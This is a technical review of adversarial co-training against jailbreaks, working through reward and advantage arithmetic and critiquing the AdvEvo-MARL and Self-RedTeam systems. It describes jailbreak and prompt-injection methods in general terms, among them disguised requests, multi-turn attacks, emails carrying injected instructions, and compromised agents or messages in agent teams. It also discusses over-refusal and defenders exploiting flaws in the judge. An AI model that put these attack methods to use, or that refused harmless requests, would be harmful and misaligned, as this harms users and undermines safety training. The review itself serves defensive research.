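# Training attackers and defenders together to harden language models against jailbreaks

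## Jailbreaks, red teaming and the training loop

Before releasing a large language model, developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, while still answering ordinary ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model produce content that this safety training should prevent. It usually takes a request the model would refuse if asked plainly and changes the wording, framing or format until the model no longer refuses. One response is adversarial co-training, which trains two language models in a single process so that each adapts to the other. The attacker learns to write jailbreaks, and the defender learns to resist them while staying useful. Researchers also call this co-evolution, or self-play when one model takes both roles. The goal is internalised safety, meaning that the resistance comes from the defender's own weights rather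 than a separate filter.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trace jailbreaks from hand-written role-play and simple disguises, such as encoding a request or translating it into a rarely used language, to automated methods. These methods search for a working prompt or have a second model repeatedly rewrite a failed one. Some recent attacks spread the request over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming.

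All of these come from the user. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider places hostile instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might read an email with instructions to forward the inbox's contents to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing improper, and forwarding mail is an ordinary task, so a model that has only learned to spot harmful requests may not refuse.

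### Why a fixed set of attacks leaves gaps

Developers look for these failures by red teaming, which means attacking one's own system before someone else does. The term goes back to US military simulations of Soviet threats in the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Usually, people or programs collect prompts that get unsafe answers from the model, developers fine-tune it on safe answers to those prompts, and the process repeats some months later.

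Each cycle trains the model on a static attack set, which does not change in response to the defender. The model can do well on such a set by learning something narrow, for example that a certain style of role-play precedes a harmful request, and the same request then gets through when it is framed differently. An adaptive attacker exploits this by revising the attack based on how the particular defender behaves. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weakness in training on known attacks.

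A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful during training, because once the defender handles most of them, its answers all score about equally well and it has little left to learn. Similarly, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that an attacker trained against a frozen model overfits to weaknesses that the next version will have fixed.

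Researchers usually measure attacks and defenses by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce a harmful result. Because a model that refuses every message has an ASR of zero, they also report benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. When benign compliance drops, the model is over-refusing, which means it rejects harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A typical example is refusing to explain how to kill a stuck computer process.

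At the scale of training, another model decides what counts as harmful. This judge model labels or compares outputs to provide the training reward. It can be an off-the-shelf moderation model, as in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (2024), or a general-purpose model with a scoring rubric, as in the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

### One round of training

The systems of 2025 and 2026 differ in many details, but most of them run some version of the following loop.

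1. The trainer draws a seed prompt, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues give a pair of the kind they use: a program that deletes government files, and a program that reads public ones.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. It should make a harmful request stealthier without losing the harmful intent, and make a harmless request look suspicious without making it harmful.
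3. The defender receives the rewritten prompt, without the seed, and answers.
4. The judge model labels the exchange. In Liu and colleagues' system it settles three yes-or-no questions: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. A fixed rule turns the labels into two rewards. The defender earns points for harmless answers and for refusing when, and only when, it should. The attacker earns points when the defender fails on either count.
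6. The training algorithm updates the attacker on its reward and the defender on its own. Some systems do both from the same batch of exchanges; others freeze one side while the other learns, then swap.

The attacker and defender have both changed slightly by the start of the next round. The judge normally stays the same, so it repeats its labeling errors throughout training, and both models can come to rely on them.

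Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds in the first step so that the defender can't get full reward by refusing everything. If every seed were harmful, a defender that gave the same refusal to every message would always respond correctly, and no attacker could lower its reward. Suppose their reward rule gives +1 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one, plus another +1 for choosing correctly between refusing and answering and −1 for choosing wrongly. Refusing a harmful prompt then earns 2, while refusing a harmless one earns 0, because the +1 for doing no harm is offset by the −1 for refusing. With an even mix of prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2.

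The second half of that rule matters as much as the seeds. If the judge checked answers only for harm, refusing a harmless request would still earn a full score, and no strategy could beat refusing everything, however many harmless seeds the trainer added. Several early systems had this defect.

### From rewards to updates

In reinforcement learning, each model is called a policy: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model produces an answer by sampling one token after another, and the judge's verdict on that answer is converted into a number, the reward. Training then changes the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more probable. Because a reward of 1 means little if every answer gets 1, the algorithm uses the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than some baseline. A positive advantage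 raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the update.

Pushing too hard on a few samples can ruin a language model, so the common algorithms limit how far training can move it in two ways. Clipping, which comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits each step. The algorithm compares a token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated the answer. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that there is no incentive to push this ratio further once it leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, an update that raises a good token's probability from 10% to 12% gets the full benefit, and going beyond 12% adds nothing until the model has generated fresh answers. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence,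 a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, limits the total change over training. It penalizes the model for drifting from the original model's output distribution, which helps both defenders and attackers preserve fluency and general ability. It also keeps an attacker close to ordinary language, which makes it less likely to end up repeating one phrase that happens to work.

PPO estimates its baseline with a second network, the critic, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm that does without the critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group of answers provides its own baseline:

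advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take one attack and let the defender answer it four times. One answer is a proper refusal and scores 1; the other three comply and score 0. The mean is 0.25, so the refusal lies 0.75 above it and each of the others 0.25 below. The squares of these deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625; their average is 0.1875, whose square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The refusal therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each compliant answer −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The lone success gets three times the push of any one failure, and the four advantages add up to zero. (Some programs divide the squares by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the quality of the estimate depends.)

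If all four answers score the same, every deviation and the standard deviation are zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers were all excellent or all dreadful. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for yes-or-no rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G when k of G answers succeed. For four answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when two succeed, 0.43 when one or three succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail.

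When one side is much stronger, every attempt in a group often gets the same result. A policy that succeeds with probability p produces a unanimous group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, so an attacker that succeeds one time in twenty, working in groups of four, learns nothing from 81% of its groups. A defender that pulls ahead early can therefore stop the attacker from learning, and then the defender has no serious opponent to learn from either. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker alone for a while before co-training begins, to keep the defender from dominating. Wen and colleagues give the attacker a warm-up of supervised training on example attacks before reinforcement learning starts, mainly because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks.

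Near-ties cause a different problem. Suppose the judge gives graded scores and the four answers receive 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The 0.01 difference may be only noise in the judge, but the formula still returns +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one clear success and three clear failures (ignoring a tiny constant that programs add to the denominator). Noise can therefore influence training as much as a real difference between answers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to GRPO partly for this reason in *REINFORCE++*. They write that the advantage can "explode", but this is an overstatement because with four answers it cannot exceed 1.73.

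REINFORCE++, like GRPO, has no critic, but it normalizes using the mean and standard deviation of the whole training batch, often a thousand or more answers to many different prompts. Four equally bad answers to one attack therefore fall below the batch mean and lose probability. A variant subtracts the group's mean before scaling by the batch, so a group of answers with equal scores again gives no training signal. REINFORCE++ also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it as a separate term. The evidence that REINFORCE++ works better than GRPO is mixed and comes from outside safety. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8. After training on 30 competition mathematics problems, a model trained with GRPO solved 95% of them and none of the following year's, while one trained with REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. In co-training, Liu and colleagues use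 REINFORCE++, while Wen and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues use GRPO.

### The two sides as players in a game

Much of the literature describes the loop in terms of game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards always add up to zero. The main parts of the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually zero-sum, though designers often add terms for one side only, such as a bonus for correctly formatted output.

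A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Here, it would mean that the attacker couldn't get a higher score from the judge by writing prompts differently against this defender, nor could the defender by answering this attacker differently. Several papers prove that a defender at equilibrium would be safe according to the judge's scores, but training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

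### Precursors, 2022 to 2024

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) established the attacking half of the loop. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier for offensive language judged its replies. Of half a million questions generated by prompting a language model, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised this to more than 40% at the weakest KL penalty tested, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, because the attacker had converged on one hypothetical that worked. The experiment did not repair the failures it found, so the target stayed fixed and nothing forced the attacker to find a second trick.

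*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained the attacker and the target together. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target, a 65-billion-parameter model, answered them. The team then fine-tuned the attacker on its new successes, and the target on those of its answers that two reward models rated both safe and helpful. Four rounds cut the violation rate by up to 84.7%, and helpfulness on ordinary prompts held steady. The check on helpfulness was ahead of its time, but the learning rule was weaker because supervised fine-tuning only imitates successes. Failed attacks and unsafe answers were dropped from the data, whereas reinforcement learning would have given them a negative advantage and made them less likely. By the last round, the target had almost stopped improving on the attacker's prompts, and the team had to sample several answers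 to each one to find enough to train on.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced reinforcement learning on both sides in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, and say they were the first to treat the red teaming of language models as a game. They kept a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all with 3 billion parameters, and used PPO to train each new model against a mixture of earlier opponents in three-turn conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) on the opening prompts, which people had written, fell from 52% to 1%. In later turns, where the trained attackers wrote the prompts, it settled near 10%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because the toxicity model that supplied the reward was also used to determine which attacks had succeeded. The reward did not include helpfulness. The team measured it afterwards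 and found that safety training reduced it, but reported that longer conversations made the loss smaller.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, simplified the arrangement to one attacker and one defender, separate models that took turns training with PPO. The attacker received extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones, and in their tests this bonus accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. On 2,000 prompts from a red-teaming collection by the AI company Anthropic, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.3% after training against a learning attacker without the bonus, and 4.5% with the bonus. On prompts from known jailbreak methods, the rates were 16.7%, 15.4% and 10.4%.

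The defender's reward in that experiment was based only on the probability a classifier assigned to its answer being safe, and Zheng and colleagues left helpfulness to future work. The reward did not discourage blanket refusal, so some of the fall in ASR may have come from the defender refusing more requests of every kind. The later systems added harmless seeds and a penalty for refusing them.

### Benchmarks that recur

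Most co-training papers report results on some of the same tests.

- HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with a standard scoring procedure. *HarmBench* (2024) launched it with a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, and many papers also borrow its classifier as a judge.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains harmful and harmless prompts in plain and in adversarial form, with separate sets for training and evaluation.
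- WildGuardTest is the test set of the moderation model WildGuard; its harmful prompts serve to measure ASR.
- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", consists of hand-written role-play jailbreaks of an early type.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound harmful.
- X-Teaming is an automated attack in which several cooperating agents plan a conversation, carry it out over many turns and change course when the target refuses.

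X-Teaming is the only adaptive attack in the list. The rest are fixed sets of prompts or requests, although researchers can run adaptive attacks using HarmBench's requests. WildJailbreak results need particular care because researchers often take training seeds from the same dataset. Wen and colleagues, for example, drew 30,000 from its training set, half harmful and half harmless. The evaluation set contains related material, so for a defender trained on those seeds, a low ASR there is weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks than the same ASR on a dataset not used in its training.

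## AdvEvo-MARL: teams of agents trained to do their work and resist attack

Many applications divide a task among several language-model agents. In a software team, for example, one agent may plan, another write the code and a third test it, each working from the others' messages. An attacker has more ways to attack a team than a single model. Besides corrupting the user's request, an attacker can tamper with one agent's role instructions or insert text into a message between two agents. The next agent reads that text as another agent's work and may act on it, so one compromised agent or message can spread harm through the whole team.

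How far the harm spreads depends partly on which agents exchange messages. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compares a lone agent with teams on harmful computer tasks from the OS-Harm test. The lone agent completed 4.5% of them, a team arranged as a star 9.1%, a fully connected mesh 13.6% and a chain 15.9%. But on BrowserART, a similar test for agents that use a web browser, the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than the lone agent, which completed 10%. The paper's explanation is that every agent in a mesh sees the whole task, so the team can recognise a harmful plan before starting on it. The 2024 preprint of *NetSafe* also reports that networks are safer when their members are farther from the attacker on average.

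*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) to train the whole team against attackers that learn alongside it. The aim is for each agent to resist attacks by itself while still doing its share of the work, so that the team needs no separate guard.

### Self-checking agents and guard agents

Developers usually protect a team of agents in one of two ways. Either each agent checks what it receives before acting on it (self-checking), or an extra agent, the guard, reads every message in transit and corrects the bad ones. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a version of each, called Challenger and Inspector respectively, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. Pan and colleagues compare their method with both.

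Huang and colleagues designed Challenger and Inspector to catch mistakes, and they did this well. In one experiment with a three-agent coding team running on GPT-3.5, the researchers had the coder's instructions rewritten so that it introduced subtle bugs. The team's score on 164 programming problems fell from 76.2% to 43.3%. The score rose to 70.7% with Challenger, 74.4% with Inspector, and 75.0% with both, which recovered 96.4% of the loss.

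A jailbreak is harder to check for than a bug, because code either passes its tests or fails them, while a harmful instruction may be perfectly competent. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent checking only its own input will miss harm that arises across several agents, as when one agent splits a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces and delegates them. They object to the guard because it adds overhead, more so if the team needs several, and because it is a single point of failure. An attacker who gets past it faces agents with no defences of their own.

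The experimental results below support the argument about self-checking, but the argument about guards remains largely theoretical. None of the tested attacks targets the guard itself, and the paper gives no figures for the overhead of running one. AdvEvo-MARL moves the overhead to training, where every agent in the team needs reinforcement learning.

AdvEvo-MARL also rejects the simpler option of giving each agent ordinary safety training separately. Agents trained alone never practise on messages from a compromised teammate, and they risk overfitting to a static set of attacks, the same weakness that motivates co-training for single models.

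### The predecessor, Evo-MARL

A first attempt, *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained a chain of three agents in which the first analysed a problem, the second solved it and the third verified the answer. In each training episode, the program picked one agent at random and inserted an attack prompt into its response and the response of every agent after it. The defenders earned +1 if the team's final answer was safe and another +0.5 if it was correct, with corresponding penalties for unsafe or wrong answers. The three agents shared one set of weights, which the researchers updated with GRPO.

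To avoid a conflict of objectives, Pan and colleagues evolved a pool of attack prompts instead of training attacker models with reinforcement learning. The program randomly altered prompts and recombined parts of them, tried the variants on the team, and kept the successful ones as parents of the next generation. The pool could therefore adapt to the defenders, but only through random variation and selection.

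Training improved safety at both model sizes. With 1.5-billion-parameter agents, the attack success rate on HarmBench's image-and-text requests fell from 69% to 48% (the paper's text gives the drop as 22 points, not 21). With 3-billion-parameter agents, it fell from 76% to 68%. Accuracy on a sample of 100 mathematics problems rose from 43% to 48% for the smaller team and from 57% to 60% for the larger. Both teams were still far from safe, and HarmBench attacks succeeded more often against them than against an untrained team of 7-billion-parameter agents, where the rate was 36%.

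AdvEvo-MARL replaces the evolving pool with attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike self-play, it gives each agent its own weights, so that agents in different positions can learn different behaviors. It assesses each agent's own response as well as the team's final answer.

### Training the attackers and the team

Before co-training, the attackers learned the basics of writing jailbreaks through supervised fine-tuning. To create the training examples, Pan and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and rewrote them using known jailbreak techniques. A strong reasoning model then explained, step by step, how one might get from each original request to its disguised version. Another model filtered out reasoning that was contradictory, vague or off topic, leaving about 4,000 examples.

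The main stage trains attackers and defenders together. The defenders work on mathematics problems while the attackers rewrite prompts from the seed pool and try to make the team's output harmful. (Pan and colleagues report drawing 4,000 problems from MATH-500, but that collection has only 500, so they probably used the larger dataset it comes from.) When an episode ends, a judge assesses the final output. Attackers are rewarded if it is harmful, and defenders if it is safe and correct.

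If defenders were rewarded only for the final output, two agents could produce harmful text and still collect the full reward, as long as a third discarded it when writing the answer. Pan and colleagues say they therefore score defenders on their own responses too, although the reward formula contains a single safety term and does not show how they combine the individual and team scores.

### What a defender earns

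The formulas are:

defender's reward = safety weight × safety + task weight × task + format weight × format

attacker's reward = format weight × format − safety weight × safety

Safety is +1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one. Task is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Format is 0.5 when the agent puts its reasoning between the required tags and −0.1 when it does not. The safety weight is 1 and the task weight is 0.5 in the first half of training, and they swap in the second half. The paper does not give the format weight, so the figures here assume that it is 1 and the agent formats its answer correctly.

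| Outcome | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Safe but wrong | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe but correct | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the first half, a safe answer earns two points more than an unsafe one, and a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. For example, a safe but wrong answer earns 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and an unsafe but correct one earns −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. After the swap, safety is worth one point and correctness two, so the two scores reverse.

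The swap changes which mistake lowers a defender's score more. Late in training, an agent that solves the problem but also carries out an injected harmful request scores higher than one that ignores the request and gets the problem wrong. A defender still scores highest by being both safe and correct, so the swap does not directly reward harm. Pan and colleagues wanted the second half of training to emphasise task performance, and they don't test whether safety declines during it.

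If the attackers' formula uses the same changing weight, as the shared symbol suggests, the swap also halves their reward for a successful attack. Their format reward stays the same, so it makes up a larger share of the total reward they can get.

### The shared baseline

Pan and colleagues train all the agents with REINFORCE++, but they change the baseline. They compute one for the attackers and one for the defenders:

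advantage of an agent = its reward − mean reward of all agents on its side in the same episode

They expect this to make the updates less noisy and help agents on the same side learn from each other. Taken literally, though, the formula has a serious flaw, because subtracting the average cancels the safety term in the attackers' reward. The paper says this term depends on whether the team's final output is harmful, so it is the same for every attacker in an episode.

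Suppose there are two attackers and only one formats its output correctly. If the attack succeeds, their rewards in the first half of training are 1.5 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.2, so their advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. If it fails, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.1, with a mean of −0.8, and the advantages are the same, so the update doesn't depend on whether the attack worked. If both format correctly, both advantages are zero. A lone attacker's advantage would always be zero because its reward is the mean. The attackers would therefore learn to use the tags but would learn nothing about jailbreaking.

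The defenders would get a better training signal, provided that their own responses affect their rewards. Suppose all three format correctly and get credit for the right answer, but one produces unsafe text. In the first half of training they would earn 2, 2 and 0. The mean is 1.33, so the two safe agents would have an advantage of +0.67 and the unsafe one −1.33. If all three produce unsafe text, however, they earn the same reward and learn nothing, even though the attack has done the most damage in that episode.

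GRPO avoids this problem because it compares separate attempts at the same prompt, and one can succeed while another fails. Agents in the same episode share one outcome, so an attacker cannot learn from comparing them whether a different prompt would have worked.

This reading is based on the printed equations, and the training code may have done something else. If it averaged rewards over many episodes, the problem would disappear. Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of episodes and the safety term gives attackers +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The average is −0.6, so a success has an advantage of +1.6 and a failure −0.4, and the attackers can learn what works. Two other details suggest that the equations describe the training only loosely. They leave out the batch scaling that REINFORCE++ normally uses, and they put the KL penalty in a separate term, as GRPO does, instead of subtracting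 it from the reward.

The abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still describes agents in the same functional group as sharing "a group-level mean-return baseline", but doesn't specify whether the mean covers one episode or many. Pan and colleagues linked to code for Evo-MARL, but their paper on its successor, *AdvEvo-MARL*, has no such link. What the mean covers affects how to interpret their experiments, because co-training requires attackers that improve.

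### Three networks and three attacks

Pan and colleagues tested teams of three agents built from the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They arranged the agents in three ways. In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the one before it. In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third summarises their discussion into the final answer. In a complete network, every agent exchanges messages with every other.

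Each team faced three kinds of attack:

- NetSafe, from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, makes one randomly chosen agent malicious by writing harmful traits into its profile.
- AutoInject places adversarial prompts in the messages between agents. Huang and colleagues created it to insert ordinary mistakes, by default in every message of one faulty agent, and Pan and colleagues adapted it to carry jailbreaks.
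- UserHijack adds adversarial text to the user's own instruction.

The NetSafe attack has its own test set. For the other two attacks, Pan and colleagues used 300 adversarial prompts from existing collections to attack the teams as the agents worked on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) or programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Together with NetSafe, this gives seven results for each team in each network.

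The attack success rate here depends only on the team's final output. The contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point, even if a teammate stops the harm from reaching the output. Suppose a team of three goes through ten episodes. In one, all three agents turn unsafe and the final output is harmful. In each of two others, one agent turns unsafe but the output is fine. The attack success rate is 10%, while the contagion rate is 5 out of 30, or about 17%. Contagion matters because an agent with tools can do damage before anyone reads the final answer.

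The table shows the average of the seven results for the 7-billion-parameter teams, calculated from the paper's figures. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the contagion rate, both in percent.

| Network | No defence | Self-checking | Guard agent | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.5 / 23.1 | 13.2 / 14.6 | 4.8 / 5.0 | 2.1 / 4.6 |
| Tree | 28.4 / 25.8 | 22.7 / 23.9 | 6.3 / 12.7 | 2.8 / 7.4 |
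| Complete | 30.8 / 50.3 | 22.1 / 41.0 | 8.6 / 33.0 | 6.3 / 27.0 |

AdvEvo-MARL has the lowest averages in all three networks, and its gain over undefended teams is large. Self-checking does poorly, as Pan and colleagues predicted, and in some tests it was worse than no defence. When the complete network worked on AIME under UserHijack, the attack success rate rose from 28.3% to 38.3% with self-checking. Huang and colleagues found Challenger much more useful, but they used it to catch mistakes, not jailbreaks. Small models may be poor at judging whether a message is harmful, and a prompt telling them to check cannot give them that ability.

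The guard is a much stronger baseline. In the chain, it cuts the average attack success rate from 18.5% to 4.8%, only 2.7 points above the rate with AdvEvo-MARL. The difference in the other two networks is similarly small. An untrained model of the same size, given a suitable prompt and placed between the agents, can therefore provide most of the protection.

### Where the guard does better

In 42 comparisons between a trained team and a team with a guard of the same size, the team with the guard had the lower attack success rate in four. Three of these were in the complete network, including a UserHijack test on GPQA where the rate was 10.6% for the 3-billion-parameter team with a guard and 17.7% for the trained team. The fourth was the NetSafe attack on the smaller team connected in a chain, where the rate was 2.0% with a guard and 6.9% for the trained team.

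Contagion was lower with a guard in seven pairs, sometimes by a wide margin. Under the NetSafe attack, the trained 3-billion-parameter chain had a contagion rate of 35.6%, against 2.2% with a guard. For the 7-billion-parameter chain, the rates were 19.1% and 2.7%. The guard also gave lower contagion in the tree at both sizes.

One possible reason is that the contagion rate counts the malicious agent itself. In a team of three, the rate would be 33% if that agent always misbehaved and no other agent followed it. The smaller trained team had rates close to this in both the chain and the tree, and its final outputs were seldom harmful. Its other agents may have been ignoring the malicious one, whereas a guard could also correct the malicious agent's own messages. But this cannot explain the results in the complete network, where the trained teams had lower contagion rates than the guarded teams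 under the same attack (3.7% and 2.6%, compared with 27.2% and 17.8%).

The two defences could also work together, with a guard stopping some harmful messages and trained agents resisting any that get through. Huang and colleagues got their best results for faulty coders by combining their two methods, but Pan and colleagues did not test a team with both trained agents and a guard.

Pan and colleagues also do not test a trained guard, though they cite *G-Safeguard*, which trains one for agent teams. It uses a graph neural network, a model that processes both items and the connections among them. The guard looks for anomalies in the pattern of messages and then changes which agents can communicate. Pan and colleagues compare their trained agents only with the prompted Inspector, which favours their approach, since training probably helps a guard too.

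### Discrepancies in the reported results

Several statements in the paper's text do not match its table. The text reports that other systems' attack success rate reaches 65.53% in the complete network, but in the table that figure is the contagion rate for the smaller self-checking team, whose attack success rate in the same test is 34.85%. The abstract gives 38.33% as the highest attack success rate among the baselines, but the table lists 42.57% for an undefended team and 40% for a self-checking one.

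More importantly, contagion for the trained systems exceeds 35% in six of the table's 42 cases, although the text puts it below 35% in all settings. It reaches 50.4% for the smaller team in the complete network, when the agents were working on AIME and the attacker was injecting messages. About half of the agents in that test behaved unsafely at some point, though only 6.7% of the final outputs were harmful. AdvEvo-MARL does keep the attack success rate below 20%, as claimed, and the highest value is 17.7%.

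Small differences in the AIME columns mean very little. The two years of the competition used here contain 60 questions, so each is worth 1.67 percentage points. A guard with a 3.3% attack success rate and a trained team with a 5% rate would differ by one question. Four of the reported AIME rates (4%, 6.73%, 25.58% and 30.69%) are impossible for a single pass through 60 questions. Repeated runs might explain some of them, but 30.69% is 31 out of 101, rounded, and most of the NetSafe results are also multiples of 1/101, so that figure may be in the wrong column.

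### Effects on ordinary work

Safety training did not noticeably harm the teams' other abilities. The larger trained team was more accurate than its untrained version on all three task benchmarks, by up to 3.67 points according to the abstract, and the smaller one lost at most 3%. This is encouraging because the agents practised only on mathematics but still roughly maintained their accuracy in science and programming.

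The improvement is harder to attribute to the adversarial part of the method, because the trained teams were rewarded for thousands of correct answers to mathematics problems, while the untrained teams had no reinforcement learning on such problems. Some improvement in mathematics would be likely even without attackers. Comparing the trained team with one trained only to solve the problems would separate the two effects.

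### Which parts of the method matter

Pan and colleagues removed three parts of the system, one at a time. In the first variant, the attackers did not learn, and the defenders trained on attack prompts from a fixed pool. Compared with these defenders, those trained in the full system had a 12% lower attack success rate under NetSafe and only slightly lower rates under AutoInject and UserHijack. They were also up to 4% better at their tasks.

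This suggests that a changing supply of attacks helps, but it does not establish that the attackers need to learn from their successes. An attacker can already write new prompts after warm-up, while a fixed pool repeats the same ones. Another variant, in which an attacker with frozen weights keeps writing prompts, would separate the effect of variety from the effect of learning. The distinction matters because, if the baseline equations are read literally, the attackers never learn which prompts succeed.

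Pan and colleagues also tracked the variety of the attacks. It fluctuated early in training, then rose at about the same time as the defenders became more robust, and the researchers suggest that one caused the other. But their measure compares the new prompts with the original seeds, not with each other, so an attacker that found one new trick and kept repeating it, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did, would score well.

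For the second variant, the researchers trained the defenders individually, then put them in a team. Joint training did better in every test, again by 12% on safety under NetSafe and by 4% on tasks. They attribute this to cooperation that only emerges when agents train together. The difference could also arise simply because jointly trained agents have already seen the kinds of messages that teammates send, including compromised teammates, while agents trained alone first see them in the test.

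The last variant kept joint training but dropped the shared baseline. Training became less stable, and performance got worse towards the end. Over the final 50 steps, the defenders' responses became about 13.3% shorter, which Pan and colleagues interpret as excessive caution at the expense of the task. With the shared baseline, the defenders received higher rewards throughout, and the attackers' rewards declined over time.

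Lower rewards for the attackers can mean stronger defenders or weaker attackers. If the shared baseline removed the signal for a successful attack, the attackers in that run would have stopped improving at jailbreaks, and the defenders would have had an easier and steadier task. The training curves look the same either way. Testing the defenders from both runs against the same attackers would help distinguish the two explanations. So would checking whether the attackers trained with the baseline can break a fresh team more often than they could after warm-up.

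### Untested conditions

All three test attacks follow preset rules and do not adapt to the team they face. The attackers in training wrote new prompts, but none of the reported tests lets an attacker optimise against the finished team, as a determined adversary would. Methods for this now exist, such as *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to carry out long attacks on agent teams through their tools. The AdvEvo-MARL tests also leave out instructions hidden in tool-call results, the threat that *CoER* (2026) and related systems train against.

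The fixed prompts may not be entirely new to the trained teams either. Some of the 300 come from WildJailbreak and two other public collections, and the 1,000 requests used for the attackers' warm-up come from unnamed public datasets. If the two sets overlap, the results would overstate how well the defenders handle unfamiliar attacks.

It is also unclear how well AdvEvo-MARL works at larger scales, since the largest trained agents had 7 billion parameters and every team had three members. Pan and colleagues also ran the attacks on teams built from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, without further training. In the chain and the tree, the 7-billion-parameter AdvEvo-MARL team had a lower average attack success rate. But in the complete network, GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate never exceeded 1.2% and its contagion rate never exceeded 2.5%, while the trained team's rates reached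 14.9% and 45.2%. A model that already has good safety training can evidently withstand these attacks in the hardest of the three networks. It is unknown how much AdvEvo-MARL would help such a model.

The paper doesn't measure over-refusal. Its task benchmarks contain mathematics, science and programming questions, which seldom resemble harmful requests, so a team could keep its scores while rejecting any ordinary question about medicines, weapons or computer security. Training penalises an agent for failing to solve a mathematics problem, but it also lacks harmless requests that look suspicious, which Liu and colleagues use to discourage blanket refusal. In the first half of training, refusing a problem that the agent can't solve earns the same reward as a safe but wrong attempt. Testing the trained teams on XSTest or a similar set of harmless but alarming requests would show whether they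 have become too cautious.

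## Self-RedTeam: one model playing attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues published at ICML 2026, uses a single language model to write the attacks and answer them. It also trains on harmless requests that look suspicious, and half of its seed prompts are harmless. AdvEvo-MARL instead gives every agent its own weights and does not train on such requests.

Using one model instead of two roughly halves the memory needed for training. Liu and colleagues also hope that a model attacking itself will find and correct its own weaknesses, whereas a defender trained against a different model might overfit to that model's attacks. Later systems such as AdvGame and MAGIC return to separate models.

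### One set of weights, two instructions

The two roles differ only in the instruction that precedes the text. The attacker gets an instruction to rewrite the seed prompt, while the defender gets an ordinary template for a conversation between a user and an assistant, with no hint of a possible attack.

In both roles, the model writes its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own tags. The program passes on only the answer, so the defender receives the attack but not the attacker's reasoning. The judge doesn't receive the reasoning from either role, so the reward doesn't discourage harmful text there. This would matter in an application that shows users the model's reasoning.

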